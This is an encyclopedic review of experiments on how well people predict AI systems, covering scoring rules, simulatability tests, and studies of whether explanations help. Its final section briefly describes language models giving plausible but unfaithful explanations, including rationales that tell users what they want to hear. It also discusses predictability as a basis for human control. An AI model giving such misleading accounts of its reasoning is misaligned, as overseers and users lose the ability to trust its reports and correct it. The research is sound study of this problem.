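# How well people predict what AI systems will do: the empirical studies

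## What is being predicted, and how predictions are scored

An AI system is predictable to the degree that people can say in advance what it will do. Researchers measure this by asking people for predictions, running the system and comparing the predictions with what it does. The systems studied include small classifiers (models that sort inputs into fixed categories) and game-playing programs, and many of the recent ones are large language models like those behind ChatGPT. Stronger systems have since replaced most of them, so each result applies to a particular system in a particular year.

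Much of the practical reason for predicting AI systems is to control them. An operator who cannot foresee a malfunction cannot step in before it does harm, which is why Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, call sufficient predictability a prerequisite for effective human control of AI. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, made the related point that whether a user trusts a model may depend on which cases it gets right as well as how many. Handing work over to a model that errs only where people also err makes the results no worse. But if the model errs on cases that people find easy, someone has to keep watch, and they will do it far better if they have some idea of where the errors will fall.

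### Four kinds of prediction

A person could predict a language model's exact output on a school mathematics problem, for example that it will answer 42. Or they could make a success prediction, which is a judgement, before seeing the answer, of how likely the model is to get the problem right. Some questions have no answer key, but a person can still predict the model's choice, such as which of two equally good charities it will name when a user tells it to pick one. A forecaster might also predict a benchmark score, such as the percentage of a standard set of problems that the best model will solve by the end of next year.

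Skill at one of these need not carry over to another, because they draw on different knowledge. A person can foresee success with no idea of what the output will be. Kandul and colleagues point out that past accuracy alone can be enough to predict a system's performance; an observer who has watched a model solve nineteen integrals out of twenty can reasonably predict that it will solve the next one without being able to do the integral. A pupil whose misconception matches an error in the model might predict its wrong answer exactly but, believing that answer correct, also predict that the model will succeed. In the charity example, knowing the subject doesn't help, and a person needs some knowledge of how the model tends to choose. A benchmark score is an average over many items, so a forecaster can get it right while predicting single items badly, because errors in opposite directions cancel.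 The forecast is also often for a model that nobody has built yet, and a user who predicts today's model well may have no idea how fast its successors will improve.

### Simulatability and its two tests

The research on exact outputs grew out of a debate about what makes a model interpretable. Lipton defined "simulatability" in a demanding sense, requiring that a person be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. He concluded that linear models and decision trees, which many researchers regarded as inherently interpretable, fail this test once they grow large enough, and that a compact neural network may do better than a deep tree. Large language models are far too large for a person to step through this way, but the demanding sense is still in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for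 instance, caps the depth of its decision trees so that a person can inspect the whole model at once.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed experiments in which people no longer need to follow the model's calculation. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, "regardless of the true output". In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, an output and an explanation, and say what would have to change for the model to produce a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, kept forward simulation but changed the counterfactual test so that the experimenter edits the input and the person predicts the new output. They found this easier to run at scale than asking people to invent edits. They also defined simulatability more loosely, as the degree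 to which a person can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, and most later work has adopted this definition.

Forward simulation and counterfactual simulation both test how well a person predicts a model's output, such as the label a classifier gives a film review, positive or negative. In forward simulation, the person reads "The plot creaks, but I laughed all the way through" and predicts the label. In counterfactual simulation, the person reads the same review, learns that the model labelled it positive, and then predicts the label for "The plot creaks, but I laughed twice". The second task tests whether the person can generalise from one example of the model's actual behaviour. Results on the two tests can differ. Hase and Bansal found that one kind of explanation clearly helped people in counterfactual simulation but showed no sign of helping in forward simulation.

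Terms vary from paper to paper. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) studies counterfactual questions but calls its two-phase design a forward simulation experiment. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the same kind of design in symbols. A model receives an input x, made up of a passage and a question, and gives an answer y. The experimenter keeps the passage but changes the question to make a new input x′. In phase one, the predictor sees x, y and x′ and guesses the model's new answer. In phase two, the predictor also sees an explanation e. The effect of the explanation is the gain in accuracy from phase one to phase two.

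Studies differ in how they handle cases where a person has no basis for a prediction. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), annotators saw a model's explanation of a similar answer and then considered the question "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Some thought the explanation was enough to predict the model's answer, because it compared two lifespans and the same method would apply, while others thought it was not, because it never mentioned turtles or sharks. The paper therefore counts only the cases where the explanation logically entails an answer, and reports precision, the share of those cases in which the person's prediction matches the model's output. Hase and Bansal instead required a prediction on every input, so that an explanation covering only a few easy cases could not earn a high score. Scores from the two methods are not comparable.

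### Scoring a set of predictions

For exact outputs, the usual score is accuracy, the share of predictions that are right. Predictions of success are often probabilities, and counting hits ignores most of the information in a probability. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard alternatives. Let x be the stated probability of success, and let y be 1 if the system succeeds and 0 if it fails. The Brier score of a prediction is (x − y)². Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which is −ln x after a success and −ln(1 − x) after a failure. Researchers average either score over all predictions, and lower is better.

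Both are strictly proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating what she believes. Suppose she thinks success has probability p and states x. Her expected Brier score is p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x². The derivative with respect to x is 2(x − p), which is zero only when x = p. Scoring by accuracy doesn't create this incentive, because 51% and 99% both count as predicting success.

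Forecasters can also be judged on calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that the system completes 80% of the tasks given an 80% chance of success. A forecaster discriminates well if the tasks that succeed get higher probabilities than those that fail. The usual measure of discrimination is AUC, the area under a curve that plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the cut-off for predicting "success" moves. AUC equals the chance that a randomly drawn success received a higher probability than a randomly drawn failure, with ties counting half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0.5 for coin-flipping.

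Here is how the measures work on five invented predictions of whether a model will solve a problem.

| Problem | Stated probability of success | Outcome | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | success | 0.010 | 0.105 |
| B | 0.80 | success | 0.040 | 0.223 |
| C | 0.70 | success | 0.090 | 0.357 |
| D | 0.30 | failure | 0.090 | 0.357 |
| E | 0.99 | failure | 0.980 | 4.605 |
| Mean | 0.738 | 3 of 5 succeed | 0.242 | 1.129 |

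The person was on the right side of 50% four times out of five, an accuracy of 80%. The person did much worse on log loss, but Problem E accounts for about 82% of the total, and the mean over the other four problems is only 0.26. Problem E makes up a similar share of the Brier total, but a single Brier score cannot exceed 1. If the person had said 99.9% for Problem E, the mean Brier score would have risen only from 0.242 to 0.246, while mean log loss would have risen from 1.13 to 1.59. At 100%, mean log loss would have been infinite, however good the other predictions were.

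The person's AUC is also low. Three successes and two failures make six pairs. Each success got a higher probability than Problem D and a lower one than Problem E, so the person ranked three of the six pairs correctly. That gives an AUC of 0.5, which indicates no discrimination despite 80% accuracy. The average stated probability was 74% and the success rate was 60%, which hints at overconfidence, but five predictions are far too few to judge calibration.

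*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that, if the outcomes are independent, the summed log score measures the probability the forecaster gave to the entire run of outcomes. For the table, that probability is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.01, or about 0.35%. The 0.01 makes the product much smaller, which helps explain why log loss is so severe.

Researchers disagree about whether one error should count for so much. Dimitriadis and colleagues discuss a comparison of solar-flare forecasts in which the Korean Space Weather Agency's forecast had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's (0.184 against 0.193) but ranked last on log loss because its log loss was infinite. They quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who found it unacceptable to treat a zero probability for something extremely improbable as an unforgivable sin. *Ranking earthquake forecasts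 using proper scoring rules* (2021) gives the opposing argument. If an alarm goes out whenever a probability crosses some threshold, overconfidence may put lives at risk, and then the log score is perhaps the right one. In studies of AI systems, two groups of predictors can change places when the scoring rule changes, so a ranking means little unless the study states which rule it used.

### Why every score needs a baseline

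None of these numbers means much alone. A baseline is the score of a simple rule that uses no knowledge of the particular system or task. Someone who gave 60% to all five problems in the table would have had a Brier score of 0.240 and a log loss of 0.673. The person in the example, with 0.242 and 1.129, did marginally worse than that on one measure and far worse on the other, despite the 80% accuracy. (The comparison is slightly unfair, because nobody knew beforehand that 60% would succeed. A fairer constant would come from the system's earlier record.)

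Dimitriadis and colleagues show that the mean score equals miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus uncertainty, where uncertainty is the score of the best constant forecast. A forecaster therefore beats that constant forecast only when the benefit of telling cases apart exceeds the penalty for stating the wrong probabilities. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, notes that anyone can be perfectly calibrated about a chess program with 20 legal moves by giving each move 5%. That forecast is nearly useless because it doesn't distinguish between the moves.

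For predictions of success, the baseline is often to predict that the system will always succeed. If a system gets 90% of tasks right, this baseline is 90% accurate, so a person who scores 85% has done worse than the baseline. It gets harder to beat as models improve. For predictions of exact outputs, the equivalent baseline is to predict that the model gives the correct answer. A person who knows films well will agree with a good classifier of film reviews most of the time, even if they know nothing about classifiers. Hase and Bansal dealt with this by balancing their test items between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong, so that always guessing the true label would be right only half the time. As a result, errors are much more common in their test than in ordinary use of a good model.

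Studies of explanations also need a comparison with people who make the same predictions without seeing an explanation. Hase and Bansal wrote that no earlier evaluation had included one. Kandul and colleagues add another comparison, with how well people predict other people at the same task. When a choice has no right answer, the natural baseline is the option most often picked by the model, or by models in general.

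### The claim that capability reduces predictability

These studies are of more than technical interest mainly because they bear on a claim that thinkers about advanced AI have made for decades, that more capable systems are harder to predict. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that it is impossible for a person to precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any human, even knowing the system's goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could predict all of the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the premise that the system is smarter than any human.

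The proof rules out only perfect prediction. Yampolskiy grants that people can still predict better than chance, so a person could be right nine times in ten. The proof also doesn't cover how the person arrives at the predictions. One reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objected that anybody could, in theory, work through the chess program Deep Blue's computations on paper and get its exact moves. The entry restricts its claim to prediction without machine aid, and to domains too complicated for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, where the best moves are common knowledge, a stronger program is no harder to predict. Similarly, if a sum has one right answer, anyone who can do the sum will find a model that never errs the easiest to predict. Yampolskiy mentions in passing that the amount of surprise should grow with the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system. This rule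 of thumb is more useful for experiments than the proof.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has a more careful and stronger version. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he considers a game between Garry Kasparov, who had recently retired as the world's leading chess player, and an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky cannot predict either player's moves. In any position, he would guess the same move for both, the best one he could find himself. Yet he confidently expects Kasparov to win, because he knows Kasparov's goal and Kasparov's ability to reach it. That knowledge helps him predict the result but not the individual moves.

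Arbital's entry on Vingean uncertainty makes this more precise with a thought experiment. A person assigns probabilities to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and a second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The person therefore has the same expectations about each move from either player. But an unexpected move from Deep Blue is a bad sign for its opponent, because the program probably found something the person missed, while an unexpected move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. So the person's beliefs about the outcome can include information that her beliefs about each separate move do not. On this view, as a system gets stronger, its exact outputs should become harder to predict and its success easier to predict.

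Reaching a predictable outcome by unpredictable steps may not require superior intelligence. In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a strange city, and he can foresee the arrival but not the turns. The friend need not be cleverer than he is, only more familiar with the streets. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* made a similar objection using a thermostat. If it is set to 20°C, the room's temperature is predictable indefinitely, but the times when the heating switches on are not, because they depend on the weather and on how many people are in the room. Any control system produces unpredictable steps toward a predictable result, and a thermostat is not smart. The objection seems right to me for those two examples, but it doesn't apply to chess, where both players see the whole board and the gap is one of skill. The effect also depends on the domain.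 Yudkowsky (2015) observes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a strong chess program can baffle a novice on the board, but the novice still knows that it will not reach out and upset the board.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, report that language models' average error on a broad body of text falls along a smooth curve as developers make the models larger and train them on more data with more computing power. The curve is so regular that a developer can estimate the error before paying for the training. Performance on a particular task can instead improve abruptly. Versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. Gopher, a DeepMind model,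 stayed below 30% on a multiple-choice test of knowledge (chance was 25%) at every size under 6 billion parameters and reached 60% at 280 billion. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than any one day.

They add that users may not discover an ability until somebody happens to type an input that draws it out, and that larger models tend to be harder to characterise than smaller ones. Their evidence consists of performance curves, and they asked nobody to forecast the jumps. The largest jump spans a thirteenfold increase in model size with no measurement in between, so it is little evidence of how surprised a well-informed forecaster would have been.

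In both accounts, people can foresee something general and miss something particular, but the accounts differ on whether success is foreseeable. Yudkowsky treats it as foreseeable because his examples begin with an agent whose competence is already known: Kasparov has a record, and the friend lives in the city. Ganguli and colleagues consider an earlier stage, when a new model exists but nobody yet knows which tasks it can do. Someone who had seen only the smaller versions of GPT-3 would have had good reason to predict that the largest would fail at three-digit addition, and would have been wrong on four problems out of five.

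## Experiments on whether explanations help people predict a classifier

Many of the early experiments on prediction used classifiers far smaller than GPT-3 and tested whether explanations made them easier to predict. By the late 2010s researchers had written many programs that "explain" a classifier, usually by marking the parts of an input that most influenced its output. They often promoted these programs as a way to improve people's understanding of the model. If they were right, someone who had studied a model's explanations should predict its next outputs better than someone who had seen only the outputs. Five studies published between 2018 and 2021 tested this on systems that are now long obsolete. They found that explanations mostly didn't improve people's predictions, though they did help with some simple models and simple rules.

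### A before-and-after test of five kinds of explanation

Hase and Bansal designed their 2020 experiment to avoid faults they saw in earlier ones. They used two small neural networks, one of which labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. The other took a row of data about a person, such as age and education, and predicted whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Both networks were right on a little over 80% of new cases. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had each taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten came back for a second test with different data and a different kind of explanation. The students made 2,166 predictions in all.

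In the forward simulation test, a student first studied 16 inputs with their true labels and the model's outputs. She then predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples. Next she studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, she saw each original input with its true label and the model's output. She predicted the model's output for an edited version of the input twice, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. About half of the edits left the output unchanged, so always answering "no change" would score about 50%.

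Each test used one of five kinds of explanation. LIME runs the model on many slightly altered copies of an input and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The student sees a few words or columns and their weights. Anchor looks for a short rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model nearly always gives the same output. The prototype method is itself a classifier. It gives an input the label of the most similar stored example and shows that example. The decision-boundary method edits the input step by step until the output changes, and shows the steps. The composite explanation combines all four.

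The table shows the percentage-point change in students' accuracy once they had explanations, with 95% confidence intervals. The "text" and "income data" columns together cover all the predictions, as do the two columns for the types of test.

| | Text | Income data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
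| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

LIME raised accuracy on the income data by about 11 points, with an interval from 2 to 20 (p = 0.014). Prototypes raised accuracy on the counterfactual test, with an interval from 1 to 18 points (p = 0.032). Every other interval includes zero, but most also include gains of 10 points or more, so the experiment was too small to show that the other explanations are useless. Hase and Bansal advise caution here, and I would be equally cautious about the two positive results. The table has twenty comparisons, and about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck even if no explanation had any effect.

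Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, raise the further problem that the students always predicted the same items first without explanations and then with them, so practice alone could have raised the second score. Practice probably had little effect, since several kinds of explanation brought no gain on the forward test, but a separate group that repeated the test without explanations would have shown how much practice contributed.

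In one example of how explanations can fail, the model had given a positive label to a review sentence that called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events". The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the label turned negative. Anchor had explained the original label with a rule based on the single word "bittersweet", which didn't apply to the new sentence because the word was gone. LIME gave every word it listed a weight below 0.04, against a starting value of 0.91, which wrongly suggested that changing a few words wouldn't change the label. With explanations, students got only 7 of 13 predictions right. Hase and Bansal conclude that better explanations would have to distinguish what was sufficient for an output from what was necessary.

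The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons behind an output. These ratings were a poor guide to usefulness. On the income data, composite explanations had the second-highest average rating, 5.1, but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. In the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal checked whether students were more likely to answer correctly when they rated the explanation highly. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −3 and +5 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer, so the test gave no evidence of a link but did not rule one out.

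Researchers still commonly use ratings to evaluate explanations. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, reports that explanations written by a language model raised people's perceived understanding of explanatory charts by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their perceived trust by 0.26. Given Hase and Bansal's result, these increases are weak evidence that people could predict the underlying models any better.

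### How an explanation can leak the answer

People who see an explanation of an output while predicting that output may only be reading the answer off the explanation. Hase and Bansal's LIME display included the model's predicted output, so showing it beside a test item would have given away the answer. An explanation in words can also reveal the output. *INTERROLANG* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that answers questions about a classifier in conversation. One of its sample explanations, for a hate speech detector, is that the text contains several insults about people's bodies. A reader could guess the label from that without understanding the classifier. Colin and colleagues imagine the extreme case, an explanation that encodes only the output. People would predict perfectly from it without learning how the classifier works.

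One defence is to explain some cases and test people on others, as Hase and Bansal did in their forward test. In their counterfactual test, the explanation concerned an original output that the student already knew. Colin and colleagues and Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, went further and showed explanations only during training. People then have to apply what they learned to a new case, which is what the experimenters want to measure, but the design also tests their memory. Some of Hase and Bansal's students said they struggled to remember what they had learned from the examples. Arora and colleagues therefore put a test case after every two training cases, and Colin and colleagues let people consult a stock of examples during the test.

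Without a defence against leakage, a good score is hard to interpret. Feldhus and colleagues found that people predicted a classifier's hidden label more reliably from a dialogue about it than from one-off explanations. But the dialogue was about the same output they had to predict, so some of the gain may be leakage. A finding of no benefit is easier to interpret, because leakage would tend to raise scores.

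### Watching a model and reading explanations of it

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) showed explanations during the test itself in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, which makes their negative result more convincing. Their system, built in 2016, answered questions about photographs by picking one of 1,000 possible answers. They recruited 280 people online and gave each a single question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 different photographs. Some people predicted whether the system would answer correctly, and others predicted the answer itself. During the first 50 photographs, some participants learned after each prediction what the system had done. Nobody got this feedback on the last 50, which served as the test.

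Without feedback, people predicted success or failure with 62.7% accuracy, a little better than the 58.3% they would have got by always predicting success. Feedback added 13 points. The gain was larger when people predicted the system's exact answer, where accuracy rose from 21.3% to 51.1%. Always naming the system's most common answer to the question would have scored 31.4%. That is higher than people scored without feedback, when they had no way to know which answers were common, but well below what they scored with it.

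People had mostly learned flawed patterns in the system's answers. It often answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the photograph showed. When asked the time, it gave answers like "daytime" instead of reading a clock. When asked how many people were present, it relied on the rough layout of the scene instead of counting. The exact-answer task paired questions with random photographs, and an earlier estimate found that about four in five such pairings make no sense, as when the question is about an umbrella and there is no umbrella. The system answered these questions anyway, and fifty examples were enough for people to see how it answered them.

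Chandrasekaran and colleagues then added three kinds of explanation. One was a bar chart of the system's confidence in its top five answers, with the answers hidden. Another highlighted the parts of the photograph and the words of the question that the system had weighted most. The third, called Grad-CAM, was a heat map of the image regions that led to the system's top answer. None of them made a statistically significant difference on either task, with or without feedback.

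The heat maps contained some information about when the system would fail, but people evidently couldn't extract it. A small neural network trained on the question and the Grad-CAM map predicted success or failure with 73% accuracy, compared with 65% for one trained on the question and ordinary image features. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see nonexistent patterns in the explanations.

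Each participant saw only one question, so the study shows that people can learn a system's habits in a very narrow setting, but it doesn't establish that they should watch models instead of reading explanations of them. When Arora and colleagues gave people much more contact with a model on a harder task, watching it helped them little.

Their models judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One was linear, so it gave each word a fixed weight and added up the weights. The other was based on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Each of 173 participants spent about 90 minutes on 30 reviews. For each review, they guessed the model's verdict, then edited the text to reduce the model's confidence in that verdict and saw how the model responded to each change. Participants made 7.5 edits per review on average, so each saw the model's output on about 225 different texts.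 In the training phase, some participants also saw highlighting that showed how much each word had counted.

People tried to predict whether a model would label a hotel review fake or genuine, where chance accuracy is 50%. For the linear model, they were right 53.1% of the time without explanations and 54.5% with them. For the BERT model, they were right 57.1% of the time without explanations and 55.7% to 60.5% with them, depending on the kind of explanation. No explanation made a statistically significant difference. People can tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones about 60% of the time, and these models were right almost 90% of the time. If people and models make unrelated mistakes, someone who ignored the model and just judged the review would match its verdict about 58% of the time. The participants' scores were below this or only slightly above it, so there is little sign that they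 used any knowledge of the model.

Arora and colleagues consider this a stronger negative result than the earlier ones, partly because people could probe the models so freely and partly because it covers a linear model. Lipton had warned that even a linear model can be too large to follow, and one with a separate weight for each of the many words in hotel reviews seems to be an example.

Some participants nevertheless learned how to change the BERT model's verdicts. They had seen lists of the 20 words most associated with each verdict, which Arora and colleagues took from a linear model trained to imitate BERT. In the test phase, without the lists, they flipped the verdict on 32% of reviews by editing them, compared with 12% for people who had seen no explanations, but they predicted verdicts no better. This makes sense, because a person can push a verdict one way with a few known words but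 has to weigh everything in the review to predict it. Arora and colleagues recommend editing tasks, arguing that they can distinguish good explanations from bad ones where prediction tests cannot. That is a fair reason to add them, but an editing score doesn't show whether people can predict what a model will do.

### Where explanations did help

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) varied the simplicity of a linear model that estimated the prices of New York apartments. Of the 3,800 people who took part across four experiments, some saw a version that used two features (floor area and number of bathrooms), and others saw one that used eight. Some saw the formula, with the dollar value of each feature, and others did not. Every group saw the same apartments and the same estimates, so any difference in their results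 had to come from how the model was presented.

In the first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to guess the model's estimate for each new apartment and measured how far off they were. People who could see the two-feature formula were clearly the most accurate. Those who could see the eight-feature formula were the least accurate, worse even than people who saw no formula and had only watched the model price ten apartments in training. Both findings held in the second experiment, which scaled prices down to ordinary American levels. A person can more or less work out the answer from two features, but the extra information in the eight-feature formula seems to have got in the way.

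Colin and colleagues found a similar divide with images. They recruited 1,150 people online for three tasks, each with a different image classifier and about 240 usable participants. Participants saw five images with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its output on seven new ones, and did this three times. In training, some saw only the outputs, and others also saw heat maps from one of six explanation methods. A further group saw heat maps unrelated to the classifier, to test whether a map helps merely by making people look more closely. Those maps left accuracy about the same or slightly lower.

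The first classifier labeled animals as huskies or wolves based on the background, such as snow or grass, and ignored the animal itself. Without explanations, people predicted its outputs with an average accuracy of 62% over the three tests. With Grad-CAM maps they reached 82%, the largest gain in any of these studies. The second classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that people cannot easily tell apart by shape, and the best maps raised accuracy from 75% to 85%. The third classifier told kit foxes from red foxes, and it had misclassified half of the images shown. People averaged 60% without explanations, and no explanation method measurably improved their accuracy.

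Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows which part of an image a classifier relies on, but not which feature of that part matters. If the map highlights snow, the rule is obvious, but if it highlights a fox's ear, the viewer still doesn't know whether the ear's shape, width or colour matters. In support, they found that the maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes were more alike. The explanation fits the results well, but with only three tasks it is at best a plausible hypothesis.

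They also found that the standard automatic measure of a heat map's quality, which is how accurately the map reflects what drives the classifier, did not predict how much the map helped people. No method was best in every case. The simplest method, saliency, was among the least useful for huskies and wolves but among the most useful for leaves.

Explanations helped most clearly when the model followed a rule that fits in one sentence and that people would not have guessed unaided. Examples are the classifier that relied on the snow behind the wolves and the two-feature price formula. The income data may be another, if a few columns largely determine the prediction. But the classification of a hotel review depends on many small influences. This pattern comes from comparing studies that differ in many other ways, and only Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied simplicity directly.

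### Whether better prediction means better decisions

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also had participants estimate each apartment's actual sale price after seeing the model's figure. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have benefited from following it. People who could see the two-feature formula predicted the model best, yet they followed it no more closely than people who saw eight features and no formula.

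The results were worse for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the model's estimate was far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to that estimate than people who couldn't. Too much detail may have distracted them from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and among them the difference nearly disappeared.

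In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) object to prediction tests in general, calling prediction a "proxy task". Designers of explanations usually want people to make better decisions with a system's help, and predicting the system's output is only a stand-in for that. People have to study the explanations to take a prediction test, but when making a decision they can skip them, and often will because thinking takes effort. An explanation could therefore do well in the test and be useless in practice, or the reverse.

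They tested this with photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. One group of 183 people predicted the AI's judgement. Another 102 people made the judgement themselves, most of them with the AI's advice. Explanations showed either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients that the AI had recognised. In the prediction task, people were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, and most said they would prefer to use the AI that showed similar meals. In the decision task, most preferred the ingredient lists. But when the AI's advice was wrong, people still answered correctly 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% with ingredient lists, a difference that had not appeared in the prediction task.

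The experiment supports the objection less firmly than the paper's title suggests. People's preferences reversed between the two tasks, but their overall accuracy did not depend on the kind of explanation in either task. Accuracy differed between explanations only when the AI's advice was wrong. The prediction scores were also poor. Participants knew the true fat content of each meal, and the AI was right 75% of the time, so they could have scored 75% by always predicting that the AI would answer correctly. They scored 64%. Because they did worse than this simple rule, the tie between the two explanations may only mean that the test was too weak to separate them.

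People can do well on decision tests by copying the AI's advice. In the same experiment, people were right 46% of the time without advice, 68% with advice alone, and 74% with advice and explanations, so most of the improvement required no understanding of the AI. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) makes a related criticism of experiments in which wrong explanations harmed performance. Those experiments measured how accurate the person and the AI were together, so the harm could have come from misplaced trust rather than a worse understanding of the model. A prediction test avoids this problem, and as Colin and colleagues point out, it gives people no credit for just liking an explanation. It is also cheaper. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that experiments with realistic decisions take a lot of time and money.

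The objection also applies only where prediction stands in for something else. An operator who must foresee a malfunction to prevent it needs the prediction itself. For someone choosing which explanation to build into a medical or lending system, a prediction score is weak evidence, and Buçinca and colleagues are right that it can't replace a test of the decisions people make with the system's help.

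More recent work has not overturned the results of 2018 to 2021, partly because little of it repeats those experiments. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, 128 (0.7%) included any evaluation with people. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey which found that the results of user studies often conflict on trust, understanding and performance. The survey attributed this mainly to differences in the studies' methods.

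*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of results from 4,589 participants that compares decisions supported by explained AI with unaided ones. It may be useful on decisions but is less so on prediction. Its comparison also doesn't separate the effect of explanations from the effect of the AI's advice, and in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment the advice alone accounted for most of the gain.

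Results still differ between studies. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people who judged loan applications understood the AI's information less well when they also got counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the output. In *SIMXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept an existing system's explanations but replaced the program that discusses them with the user. With the new program, their 30 participants completed tasks more accurately and in fewer turns.

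Researchers now run most prediction tests on language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* adapts Hase and Bansal's before-and-after design to models' explanations of their own answers. Some researchers also have a second language model make the predictions instead of a person, though *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the second model can predict without using the explanation.

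## Experiments with language models' own explanations and reasoning

A language model can explain its own answers without a separate program such as LIME, and researchers call these texts self-explanations. They include chains of thought, which set out steps before the answer, and post-hoc explanations, which justify the answer afterwards. Both are ordinary prose and far easier to read than a heat map. Since 2023 researchers have tested whether self-explanations help people or language models predict what the explaining model will do. They have improved language models' predictions a fair amount and people's predictions only a little.

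### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

An explanation is plausible if it convinces the reader, usually because its facts are right and its steps follow. It is faithful if it reflects what caused the output. Suppose a model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode but gives low income as the reason. If the applicant's income is low, the explanation is plausible. But a reader who believes it will wrongly expect the model to refuse a poor applicant from any other postcode.

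Language models are prone to giving misleading explanations because they learn to explain by imitating people, who explain their own decisions and not the model's. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model may give a coherent but misleading rationale because it hallucinates or tends to tell users what they want to hear. Readers often fail to notice bad reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read chains of reasoning, some with errors. Their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, and when they missed an error, their trust was about the same as for sound chains.

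A faithful explanation doesn't necessarily help a reader predict what a model will do. As *Do Models Explain Themselves?* points out, a list of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but useless to a person. An explanation can also help a reader predict the model's answer while leaving out something that influenced it. One common test of faithfulness plants a hint in the prompt and marks the explanation as unfaithful if it never mentions the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such an explanation may only be incomplete, and may still contain enough for a reader to work out the model's answer.

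### Inferring a model's answers from its explanation

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* tests explanations by having people draw conclusions from them. In the paper's main example, GPT-4 answers yes to the question "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" It explains that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, do not commonly eat pork.

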